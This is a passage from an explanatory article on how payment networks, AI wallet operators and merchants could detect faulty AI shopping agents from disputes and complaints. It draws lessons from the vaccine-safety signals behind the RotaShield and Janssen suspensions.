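Payments a bank declines do not count, because a transaction settles when the money moves. Price makes no difference either, so a dispute over a $5,000 holiday booked for the wrong dates adds as much to the ratio as one over a $5 phone case in the wrong colour.

Visa initially classed a merchant in most regions as excessive if its ratio reached 2.2%. On 1 April 2026 it lowered that threshold to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. The merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. With that many events, random variation in the count is less than 3%, so a merchant rarely reaches the threshold by chance. But a shop with 20,000 sales a month stays out of the programme even if customers dispute 7% of them, because that is only 1,400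 disputes.

Visa calculates the same ratio for each acquirer, the bank that handles card payments for a group of merchants. An acquirer is above standard at 0.5% and excessive at 0.7%, again with a minimum of 1,500 events in most regions. The merchant threshold applies only if the acquirer is below both of these levels. Suppose an acquirer's merchants make two million sales a month with a ratio of 0.4%, and the acquirer takes on a new merchant with 400,000 sales a month and a ratio of 1.4%. The new merchant is under its own threshold, but it raises the acquirer's ratio to 0.57%, which is above standard. Acquirers therefore have a reason to act against a merchant before Visa would.

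Visa requires the merchants and acquirers it identifies to introduce controls to reduce the risk. Merchants' own banks can impose harsher consequences. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide to agent purchases by the law firm Goodwin, says that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their payment services. Losing card payments would be an almost complete pull-back for an online shop.

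The programme also includes a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a strange charge and complaining. Criminals sometimes test large numbers of card numbers automatically to find valid ones, which Visa calls enumeration. A merchant exceeds the limit when enumeration accounts for at least 300,000 payment attempts in a month and at least 20% of all attempts, including declined ones.

### One purchase, from sale to count

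Suppose a shopping agent buys running shoes in the wrong size on 5 March. The shopper's bank pays the merchant's bank through Visa, and the sale counts toward the March total of settled transactions. When the shoes arrive, the shopper asks for a refund. The merchant refuses because it delivered what the agent ordered.

Cardholders commonly have 120 days to dispute a purchase, which in this case means until 3 July. The shopper calls the bank on 5 May. The bank files a dispute, credits the shopper and recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The dispute then counts towards the ratio of May's disputes to May's sales. If the shopper had waited until the last day, it would have counted towards July's ratio.

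May's count can therefore include purchases from as far back as early January. The merchant may contest the dispute, which takes more time, but Visa's overview of the programme does not list disputes that a merchant later wins among the exclusions. The ratio measures how often customers complain through their banks, whether or not the complaints are upheld.

### Growth hides a bad rate, and a pull-back exaggerates it

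The disputes in the ratio concern older sales than the ones they are divided by, so the ratio is reliable only when sales are steady. The table follows a merchant whose monthly sales grow from 100,000 to 400,000. Customers dispute 2% of sales, always two months after the sale. At the start of the fourth month, the merchant discovers the problem by other means, cuts sales back to 100,000 and makes repairs that reduce the dispute rate to 0.5%. The last two columns compare Visa's method with Mastercard's, which has traditionally divided a month's chargebacks by the previous month's sales.

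| Month | Sales | Share eventually disputed | Disputes received | Ratio to same month's sales | Ratio to previous month's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

During the three bad months, Visa's ratio never exceeds 0.5%, although the merchant has already made the sales that will lead to 14,000 disputes. The ratio passes 1.5% only after the repair and peaks in the second good month. Anyone who judged the pull-back by this ratio would conclude that it had failed. If the merchant responded by halving its sales again in month 5, the ratio would reach 16%. If it paused sales completely, disputes would keep arriving with no sales to divide them by.

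Using the previous month's sales corrects for only one month of the two-month delay. In month 3, it gives half the true rate instead of a quarter. It also postpones the false alarm by a month but does not reduce its peak.

If sales grow by a constant factor $g$ each month and disputes arrive $d$ months after the sale, the same-month ratio equals the true rate divided by $g^d$. With a delay of two months, growth of about 16% a month brings a true rate of 2% below Visa's threshold of 1.5%. If the denominator is the previous month's sales, the growth needed is just over 33% a month.

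Payments by AI agents may well grow that fast, because they are starting from very little. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, described a market in which people already shop with AI but agents do not yet pay. A month later Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Partner numbers are only a rough guide to purchases, but if purchases doubled every month, a dispute ratio with a two-month delay would show a quarter of the true rate.

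As with the shopping agent's complaints, the merchant can fix this by sorting disputes by purchase date and dividing, for example, those about March purchases by March sales. In the table, this gives 2% for each of the first three months and 0.5% for each month after the repair. But the March figure is not final until the filing window closes in July, so the merchant has to rely on a nowcast until then.

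### Double counts, false disputes and refunds

Even with the right denominator, the ratio doesn't measure the share of purchases that went bad, because Visa adds fraud reports and disputes together and one purchase can produce both. When a cardholder reports a stolen card number, the bank may send Visa a fraud report and also file a dispute over the same purchase. If every bad purchase at a merchant were counted twice in this way, the merchant would reach 1.5% when only 0.75% of its sales were fraudulent. A dispute over the wrong shoes involves no fraud report and counts once, so a merchant with many stolen-card purchases can have twice the ratio of one with equally many unhappy customers.

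Some disputes come from buyers who received what they ordered and regret it. Goodwin expects agents to make this more common, since a shopper who merely dislikes the agent's choice can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. False disputes make a real rise in bad purchases harder to detect. If the shopping agent in the earlier calculations also drew five false reports a day, the alarm would come on day 37 instead of day 28, after 740 extra bad purchases instead of 560.

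Merchants can remove some fraud reports and disputes from Visa's count. Visa excludes a fraud report if the merchant meets Visa's standard of evidence that the real cardholder made the purchase. It excludes a dispute if the merchant resolves it through a pre-dispute service, typically by refunding the customer before the bank completes the filing. Both exclusions apply only if the information reaches Visa before it extracts the month's data, so otherwise identical cases can count or not depending on timing.

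The rule encourages merchants to give refunds, which is good for customers. But a merchant that refunds half of its would-be disputes can halve its ratio without making fewer mistakes. The ratio then measures how many complaints the merchant failed to settle. That may be what a card network cares about most, because disputes are costly for banks. An agent's operator wants to know how often the agent buys the wrong thing, so it also needs to count the mistakes that were refunded.

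A fixed threshold also has an advantage over the alarms described so far, which compare reports with an agent's own past. A merchant that has always treated customers badly would never set off such an alarm, because its baseline is already high. Visa's threshold catches such a merchant, as long as the merchant is large enough and does not use refunds to stay below the threshold.

### Who pays when the agent chooses badly

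Card networks already deal with fraud and non-delivery. Agents add another problem, which is purchases that the shopper authorized and received but did not want. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. Existing dispute procedures may help the family, but Wagman argues that they do not clearly settle who should bear a loss caused by the agent's judgement. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay likewise calls the division of liability largely unresolved for anything beyond straightforward fraud.

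Liability rules affect how many harms are reported, because people report a loss when they have a chance of getting the money back. In the United States, that chance depends partly on the type of card. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumer accounts, a payment is presumed authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also treats most such payments as authorized, but it lets consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin concludes that this gives credit-card users more scope to reverse an agent's purchase, usually at the merchant's expense. If an agent's users switched from credit cards to debit cards, disputes could fall even if the agent kept making the same mistakes.

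Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Goodwin summarizes the framework as requiring a company that offers such payments to register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of the transaction. The web-agent company TinyFish adds, in *The chargeback form has no box for this*, that Visa holds cardholders responsible for an agent's purchase as though they had made it themselves. If banks apply that rule strictly, shoppers will have little reason to report an agent's bad choice as an unauthorized payment. Some will give up, and others will report a defective or misdescribed product, which puts the complaint in the wrong category.

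Another TinyFish article, *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, reports that Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days and that neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a dispute code for agents' mistakes. An order confirmation shows what the agent bought but not how the agent interpreted the shopper's request, which an operator would need to know to find the fault. Without a separate code, banks file disputes over an agent's misunderstanding under the same categories as other disputes.

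In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express says it plans to cover purchases on its US credit cards when an AI agent's purchase differs from what the cardholder asked for. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it a record of the request that the cardholder has authenticated. The cardholder must first try to return the item, where possible. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was too subjective to check, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The specification for registering agents was still under development when the company set out these terms.

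American Express also intends to protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent was at fault, Musat reports in the payments publication The Paypers. This could lower the chargeback count without any improvement in the agent. In the earlier example, shoppers reported four duplicate orders and one overpriced purchase a day. A duplicate clearly deviates from a request for one shirt, so those four reports could become claims to American Express or returns to the merchant. An overpriced shirt may not deviate from a request for a "good" shirt, so that report could still become a chargeback. Chargebacks would then fall from five a day to one.

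An American Express spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new system would reduce disputes and chargebacks because only verified agents could pay and the company would authenticate cardholders first. It may do so, but a fall in chargebacks would not confirm this, because the compensation scheme would also reduce them. Judging whether agents had improved would require looking at the number of chargebacks, claims and returns together.

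Compensation may also lead shoppers to report small mistakes they would otherwise have ignored, so a rise in claims after the scheme begins would be little evidence that agents were getting worse. American Express could interpret the figures better than most, because it would have the cardholder's request, the charge and the claim. It would also pay for the errors. Under its terms, it may suspend or limit purchases by agents at any time, but the terms do not specify an error rate that would lead it to do so.

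### ChatGPT Wallet and the approval screen

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet lets OpenAI's agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and first offered it through dots, its personal agents.

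A user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, which the agent gives to the merchant. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*.

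The approval screen stops some mistakes before any money moves, because a user who sees two identical shirts in the basket can refuse the purchase. It may also discourage disputes about purchases that go through, since the merchant can point out that the user approved them. Refused purchases also give OpenAI a signal with no reporting delay. If users refused 3% of an agent's proposals before an update and 6% after it, OpenAI could notice within hours.

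Refusals are an imperfect sign that an agent chose badly. Users also refuse because they have changed their minds or were just looking, and they may approve a bad purchase without reading the screen carefully. A list of items and a total doesn't show whether another shop sells the same shirt for less, so users would be more likely to approve an overpriced purchase than a duplicate one. They are also less likely to complain about an overpriced purchase later.

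Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over whole purchases to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman argues that this should happen, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Removing the approval step would raise the number of disputes even if the agent's judgement stayed the same. Suppose an agent proposes 100 bad purchases a day and users catch 80 of them on the approval screen. If users dispute a quarter of the 20 that go through, banks receive five disputes a day. Without the screen, all 100 go through and banks receive 25. Disputes and harm to shoppers both rise fivefold. OpenAI would also lose the users' refusals, which could have shown that the agent's judgement had not changed.

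OpenAI could avoid some of that loss by first removing the approval step for only a random share of purchases. It could then compare disputes, returns and complaints between purchases with and without the step, over the same months and with the same agent. If it later removed the step more widely, it could still require approval for a few random purchases so that it kept recording some refusals.

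### The merchant gets the chargeback

Wallet users buy directly from businesses, which still set prices and handle delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Cards keep their usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. A dispute therefore passes from the shopper's bank through the card network to the merchant's bank and the merchant, without necessarily involving OpenAI. The table shows who learns of a mistake when a shopper uses the wallet with a Visa card.

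| What the shopper does | Who learns of the mistake | Counts in Visa's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses on the approval screen | OpenAI | No |
| Returns the item to the shop | The merchant | No |
| Accepts a refund through a pre-dispute service | The merchant and the shopper's bank | Usually not |
| Disputes the charge | Both banks, Visa and the merchant | Yes |
| Complains to OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
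| Keeps the item and does nothing | Nobody else | No |

OpenAI, which can repair the agent, may also learn of a return or dispute if the shopper asks the agent for help with it. Otherwise, OpenAI receives none of the evidence in the rows where the shopper turns to the merchant or the bank. The merchant receives that evidence but does not know what the shopper told the agent, which version of the agent placed the order, or whether other merchants have had the same problem.

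Visa's thresholds would not make up for this. If the shopping agent from the earlier calculations made all of its purchases, about 300,000 a month, at one merchant, and every report became a dispute, its normal error rate would lead to 150 disputes a month, a ratio of 0.05%. For the ratio to reach 1.5%, the agent's error rate would have to rise thirtyfold, to 6% of purchases. In reality, an agent buys from many merchants, which also sell to people who shop for themselves. A merchant might have 200,000 sales a month, 10,000 of them through an agent. If customers disputed a tenth of the agent's purchases and 0.5% of the rest, the merchant's ratio would still be below 1%.

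The data needed to count disputes separately for each agent may already exist. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes distinct identifiers for purchases that agents initiate, and substitute card numbers tied to a specific agent. Visa or a large bank could use these to calculate each agent's dispute ratio across all merchants, preferably grouping disputes by month of purchase. The monitoring programme currently sets thresholds only for merchants and acquirers. Thresholds for agents would need to be much lower than 1.5%, and the ratio would still miss problems that end in a return or refund, or that customers never report.

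Visa also checks purchases before payment. Its Visa Intelligent Commerce service compares an agent's request for a card number with the user's authenticated instructions, then compares the merchant's payment request with the agent's request, as Visa explains to developers. A purchase over the spending limit could fail this check immediately, and an operator could count such failures hourly. A purchase for the wrong weekend would fail only if the user had specified the dates in a form that a computer can compare. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). That would help the merchant and the banks recognize a dispute as an agent's mistake, but it would not by itself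 notify the agent's operator of the dispute.

Goodwin observes that large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's operator bear the cost of disputes over authorization, while smaller ones seldom have the bargaining power. An operator that has to reimburse a merchant learns about every case for which it pays. These cases would come mostly from large merchants, so the operator could miss mistakes that are common at small shops with confusing product pages. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) instead places costs on the merchants that supply it with product data. It requires them to keep prices and descriptions correct and to cover third-party claims arising from that data, and it limits OpenAI's own liability to $1,000. These terms do not govern purchases or chargebacks, but under them a misleading listing costs the merchant much more than it costs OpenAI.

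The payment service Link lets users of its agent wallet request refunds or file disputes with it directly. It asks for receipts and for chat logs or screenshots of the conversation with the agent, and aims to reply within five business days. Each of these complaints can link the user's instruction to the purchase, which a merchant's chargeback cannot do. Users may still go to their bank instead, so Link would have to combine bank disputes with its own complaints and remove duplicates to get a full count.

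Merchants that bear the losses can also pull back an agent by refusing its orders. Constantin reports that United Airlines has decided to block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon prevents them from buying on its site. Other merchants may block agents by accident. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports OpenAI's warning that fraud filters can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for an attack. The operator can see a blocked order immediately, unlike a chargeback, but cannot tell from it whether the merchant has had bad experiences with this agent, distrusts all agents or has an outdated filter. Blocking also reduces the number of purchases that can lead to disputes, so an agent whose worst results were at the merchants that now block it would appear to have improved.

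## Two vaccines suspended after a few reports: RotaShield and Janssen

US health authorities suspended RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction, and the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot. Later evidence linked each vaccine to the harm. Visa, by contrast, acts against a merchant only when at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes arrive in a month. A few reports can be enough when an illness is otherwise very rare and follows soon after the dose, though the reports alone were much stronger evidence against Janssen than against RotaShield.

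### What a report establishes

The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run jointly. VAERS collects only the reports that people send in, an approach called spontaneous reporting or passive surveillance. Manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. Doctors, patients and parents may report anything they suspect, and the FDA required providers of COVID-19 vaccines to report serious events.

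A VAERS report shows that a person became ill after a vaccination and that someone thought the illness worth reporting. The diagnosis may be wrong, and the illness may be a coincidence. VAERS does not record how many people received the vaccine and stayed well, and it has no unvaccinated group for comparison. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) concludes that such reports cannot establish a cause. It also says the system is fast because it covers the whole country and reporting is simple.

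### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

RotaShield was an oral vaccine from Wyeth Laboratories against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in small children. In its trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. Later studies put the risk at very roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so about one extra case would be expected in trials of this size.

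The FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. The label mentioned intussusception, and VAERS added a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. VAERS received ten reports of intussusception between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. CDC began a national investigation in late May and alerted its vaccine advisory committee on 17 June. By 7 July, VAERS had 15 reports. On 16 July, CDC recommended that doctors postpone RotaShield until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. In October, the committee withdrew its recommendation for RotaShield and Wyeth took it off the market.

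The suspension notice, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), compares the observed cases with the number that coincidence would produce. Hospital records from New York, from before the vaccine existed, gave a baseline of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. The expected number of coincidental cases in the week after a dose was therefore

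$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{7}{365} \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \approx 15.$$

VAERS had 11 such cases among infants who received their dose before June. On their face, the reports gave no sign of danger.

But the 15 expected cases include every infant who would fall ill, while the 11 observed cases include only those reported. If doctors had reported half of all cases, the true number would have been 22. The vaccine would look harmless only if they had reported about three quarters or more, and CDC knew that reporting to VAERS was incomplete.

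VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) uses a figure of 3.8 million US infants a year. If each of them had a vaccination visit at two, four and six months, coincidence alone would have produced nearly 900 cases within a week of a visit over those eight years. Compared with the four earlier reports, even ten about a new vaccine were a great many. Yet the label had told doctors to watch for and report intussusception, which could have raised the reporting rate without any rise in harm.

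The timing was also suspicious. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill within a week of a dose, whereas a coincidental illness is about as likely in the fourth week as in the first. However, doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given five days ago than one given last month, which weakens this evidence.

CDC therefore turned to active surveillance, which looks for an outcome in a defined group whether or not anyone reports it. At Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health plan, researchers searched hospital and X-ray records and found one infant who had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Investigators in Minnesota found three. Relative to the number of doses, both results were about six times the New York baseline. CDC judged both studies too small to settle the matter. But the two results agreed, and neither depended on doctors' willingness to report.

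Another reason to pause was that rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected better data before then.

### Measuring the risk

For the national investigation, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants hospitalized with intussusception with 1,763 similar infants without it. This was a case-control study, which starts from the illness and looks back at who received the vaccine. If the vaccine were harmless, recent vaccination would be equally common in both groups. The odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high in the period from 3 to 14 days after a first dose, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 48.9.

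A second analysis compared the rate of intussusception in the days after vaccination with the rate at other times. The rate was 29 times higher after a first dose. CDC also followed 463,277 children in managed-care plans, 56,253 of whom had received the vaccine. The vaccinated children's risk was 30 times higher from day 3 to day 7 after the first dose.

The measured risk depends heavily on the period examined. Kombo and colleagues describe preliminary results with an odds ratio of 25 for days 3 to 7 after the first dose, but only 1.8 for vaccinated infants overall. The high-risk days are a small part of an infant's first year, so the average hides most of the effect. An operator who compares all complaints before and after an agent's update can similarly miss a fault that affects only a shopper's first few purchases.

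Even after a thirtyfold increase, the risk was small. Murphy and colleagues estimated that a national programme would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants. Follow-up of the managed-care group found that vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had equal risk from the fourth week onward. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that the vaccine merely brought forward cases that would have occurred anyway, because vaccinated infants should then have had fewer cases later.

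### Six reports about the Janssen vaccine

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine on 27 February 2021. By 12 April, Americans had received about 6.85 million doses, according to CDC's alert to doctors, *Cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* (2021). VAERS had six reports of a clot in the veins that drain the brain, with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the dose. On 13 April, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) disclosed the six cases and recommended a pause in the vaccine's use.

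A Finnish study, *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, shows how unusual this was. It found 18 episodes of the combination in the records of all 5.5 million people in Finland over 15 months, a baseline of 0.18 per million people in 28 days. At that rate, 6.85 million people would have about 0.6 cases in two weeks by coincidence. Under a Poisson distribution, six or more would occur about once in 20,000 such periods. The baseline rests on only 18 episodes, but even if the true rate were twice as high, six or more cases would occur only about once in 600 periods. Any underreporting of cases after vaccination would make coincidence even less likely.

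The signal depended on both parts of the diagnosis, the brain clot and the low platelets. The Finnish study confirmed 117 brain clots in all, six and a half times the number that occurred with low platelets. If US officials had counted every brain clot, they would have expected about four by coincidence, and the probability of seeing six or more would have been about one in five. The same problem had already arisen in Europe with the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. By early April 2021, European doctors had reported 222 clots in the brain or abdomen among 34 million recipients. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that this count might have been no higher than the background rate, and that the low platelets made the cases stand out.

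Officials watch many vaccines and illnesses at once and check the reports repeatedly, so a one-in-20,000 coincidence will eventually appear somewhere. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. Coincidence was a much weaker explanation here because the European cases had pointed to the same syndrome before the American reports arrived. News from Europe could have prompted doctors to look for clots after any COVID-19 vaccine, but VAERS had no reports of the combination after the two mRNA vaccines.

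An operator can apply the same reasoning to a shopping agent. Suppose three shoppers report that the agent ordered the same sofa from a dozen shops within an hour. This almost never happens unless the agent is faulty, so three reports soon after an update are strong evidence of a fault. Three extra complaints about high prices would be no evidence, since such complaints arrive every week. For the same reason, spontaneous reports are a poor way to detect an increase in a common illness such as a heart attack, as later became clear with the painkiller rofecoxib.

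Doctors also needed to know about the syndrome immediately, whatever regulators decided about the vaccine, because they often treat clots with heparin, which they should not give to these patients. By 21 April, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases of the wider syndrome, which includes clots elsewhere in the body, and three of the patients had died.

*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committee voted 10 to 4 on 23 April to recommend the Janssen vaccine for all adults again, with a warning that the clots mainly affected women under 50. The four opponents wanted stronger language about the risk to those women.

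In December, the committee voted 15 to 0 to prefer the mRNA vaccines, leaving Janssen for special situations such as an allergy to the others. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that by then there had been 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August. The reported rate had doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 cases per million doses. The committee still judged the Janssen vaccine better than none. Vaccines had been in short supply in April, but by December almost anyone could get a safer and more effective one.

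### Estimating the cases that nobody reports

When each pause began, officials knew of about 15% of the cases later found among people already vaccinated. They knew of 15 of 98 confirmed cases for RotaShield and 6 of 39 for Janssen, although the 39 include clots outside the brain. Some of the remaining patients had not yet fallen ill. The others had, but either no report had reached VAERS or reviewers had not recognized it.

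Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many cases are missing from a list. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For a disease, two independent lists of patients take the place of the two catches. Suppose a reporting system has 50 cases, a search of hospital records finds 60, and 24 patients are on both lists. The reporting system holds 24 of the hospital's 60 cases, or 40%. If it also holds 40% of all other cases, the total is

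$$\hat{N} = \frac{50 \times 60}{24} = 125.$$

The two lists together contain 86 different patients, so the method infers another 39 whom neither list includes.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make a patient more likely to be on the other. Severe cases tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half of them severely ill, the reporting system might have 48 of the severe cases and 2 of the mild ones, while the hospital search finds 50 severe cases and 10 mild ones. The lists would again contain 50 and 60 patients with about 24 in common, so the estimate would again be 125, although the true total is 200. Clerical errors push the estimate up instead. If misspelled names hid four of the 24 matches, it would rise to 150.

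In *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, Verstraeten and colleagues (2001) applied the method to RotaShield. They linked VAERS reports to cases from the case-control and managed-care studies for 19 states from December 1998 to June 1999, matching infants by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date. They found 84 cases, with 35 matches between the two sources, and estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of all cases.

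The 47% figure is too high for the time of the decision. If VAERS received 47% of at least 84 cases, it received at least 39 reports. But by 7 July 1999 it had only 15 nationwide, so most of the 39 must have arrived later, when the suspension was national news. The share known when CDC acted was therefore at most 15 of 84, or 18%. Dividing the 11 first-week cases by 47% gives an estimated total of 23, while dividing by 18% gives 61. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) reports 60 confirmed first-week cases by the end of 1999, where chance alone would have produced 7 to 16. A reporting rate measured after a scandal is therefore a bad guide to how many cases the earlier reports represent.

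An operator could try capture-recapture with shoppers' complaints and bank disputes, matched by order number. The assumption that the two lists are independent would probably fail here too, but in the opposite direction from the hospital example. A shopper who gets a refund by complaining has no reason to call the bank, so few purchases would appear on both lists and the estimated total would be too high. A random audit makes a better second list because it selects purchases regardless of whether the shopper complained.

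### Reporting rates for drugs

The most widely quoted figure for underreporting comes from Hazell and Shakir, whose review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Later papers have not always presented this figure as a median. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) says underreporting is "as high as 94%", and *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates of more than 94%.

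The figure is a midpoint of very different studies, which compared reports with the known, suspected or expected number of reactions, so it does not justify multiplying a count of reports by 17. Severe reactions are not always reported either. One Canadian study cited by Aung and colleagues found that only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, had reached the national programme. In one Australian hospital, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions. A study of several Australian hospitals found that 44% of serious allergic reactions to antibiotics and similar drugs had reached the hospitals' own reporting systems, which are easier to reach than a national one.

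Doctors seem more likely to report a reaction when it is new. In a survey described by Aung and colleagues, 81% of doctors said they would report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug, while 76% cited a reaction already being well known as a reason not to report it. This helps explain why VAERS received reports about RotaShield so soon, and why the 94% figure, which includes many familiar reactions, is probably too pessimistic for a strange illness after a new vaccine.

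Costa and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of why patients do not report drug reactions. Many patients did not know that they could report a reaction, or did not recognize one. Others assumed that any drug on the market must be safe, or found reporting too much trouble. In all three studies that found a link between education and reporting, people with more education were more likely to report. The review gives no new overall reporting rate, so it does not replace Hazell and Shakir's estimate.

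### Stimulated reporting

Stimulated reporting is the surge of reports, including reports of old cases, that follows publicity about a suspected harm. In early July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. By the end of the year, it had 112 reports for infants who had fallen ill before 15 August. On a chart sorted by report date, harm would appear to rise sharply just after doctors stopped giving the vaccine, but CDC found no cases among infants vaccinated after 16 July. Sorting by date of exposure removes the false trend, as it does for disputes over an agent's purchases.

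Most of the extra reports were genuine, with 98 of the 112 confirmed by medical records or the infants' own doctors. Worry may explain some of the reports about venlafaxine in New Zealand, but it cannot cause an infant's bowel to fold into itself, and an X-ray or an operation shows whether that has happened. Publicity about an objective harm can therefore improve a count, though the new count can't be compared directly with the earlier one.

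Early reports can also mislead officials about who is at risk. In April 2021, 13 of the 15 patients with clots after the Janssen vaccine were women under 50, and their reported rate per dose was eight times that of older women. By the end of August, women under 50 made up 26 of 54 patients, and their rate was little more than twice that of older women. Seventeen of the 54 were men, although the April count had included none. Doctors may have recognized and reported cases in younger women sooner because a brain clot is more surprising in a woman of 30 than in a man of 60. If officials had barred only women under 50 from the vaccine in April, they would have left the groups with about half of the eventual known cases exposed. An operator takes the same risk if the only purchases it blocks are of the product type named in the first few complaints.

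Doctors may also report less as attention fades. There were 4.9 known cases per million doses given before the pause, and 2.5 per million given between the pause and the end of August. The published dose counts imply that women under 50 received about 23% of doses in both periods, so a shift away from that group does not explain the fall. Doctors may have reported fewer of the cases they saw, people with other risk factors may have avoided the vaccine, or the fall may be partly due to chance, and the reports are not enough to tell which.

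### What the suspensions cost

Pausing RotaShield for a few months over the summer gave up very little protection, because it was outside the rotavirus season, as long as infants could still catch up before winter. Infants had been receiving an average of about 170,000 doses a month. If CDC had waited for the committee's decision in October, they might have received another 500,000, which would have caused about 50 obstructions at CDC's estimate of one per 10,000 doses. Of the 60 infants who fell ill within a week of vaccination, 32 needed surgery and one died.

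The permanent withdrawal is harder to judge. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. If 90% of infants had received RotaShield and it had prevented 70 to 90% of severe cases, as it did in the trials, it would have prevented about 30,000 to 40,000 hospital stays and 13 to 32 deaths a year. Murphy and colleagues' estimate implies that it would also have caused 360 to 730 obstructions a year. If one in 60 of these was fatal, 6 to 12 infants would have died, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single death. So even in the United States, the vaccine might have prevented more deaths than it caused. But parents would have been giving it to healthy infants, most of whom would have recovered from rotavirus without it.

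The balance of benefit and risk was different in poor countries. Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 children a year worldwide. Where it kills one child in 500, a vaccine that prevents half of those deaths saves 1,000 lives per million infants. RotaShield would have caused about 100 to 210 obstructions among them. More of these would have been fatal than in the United States, because many families live far from a surgeon, but even if all of them had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented many more deaths than it caused. Kombo and colleagues reported in 2001 that no country was using RotaShield. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* states that the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide.

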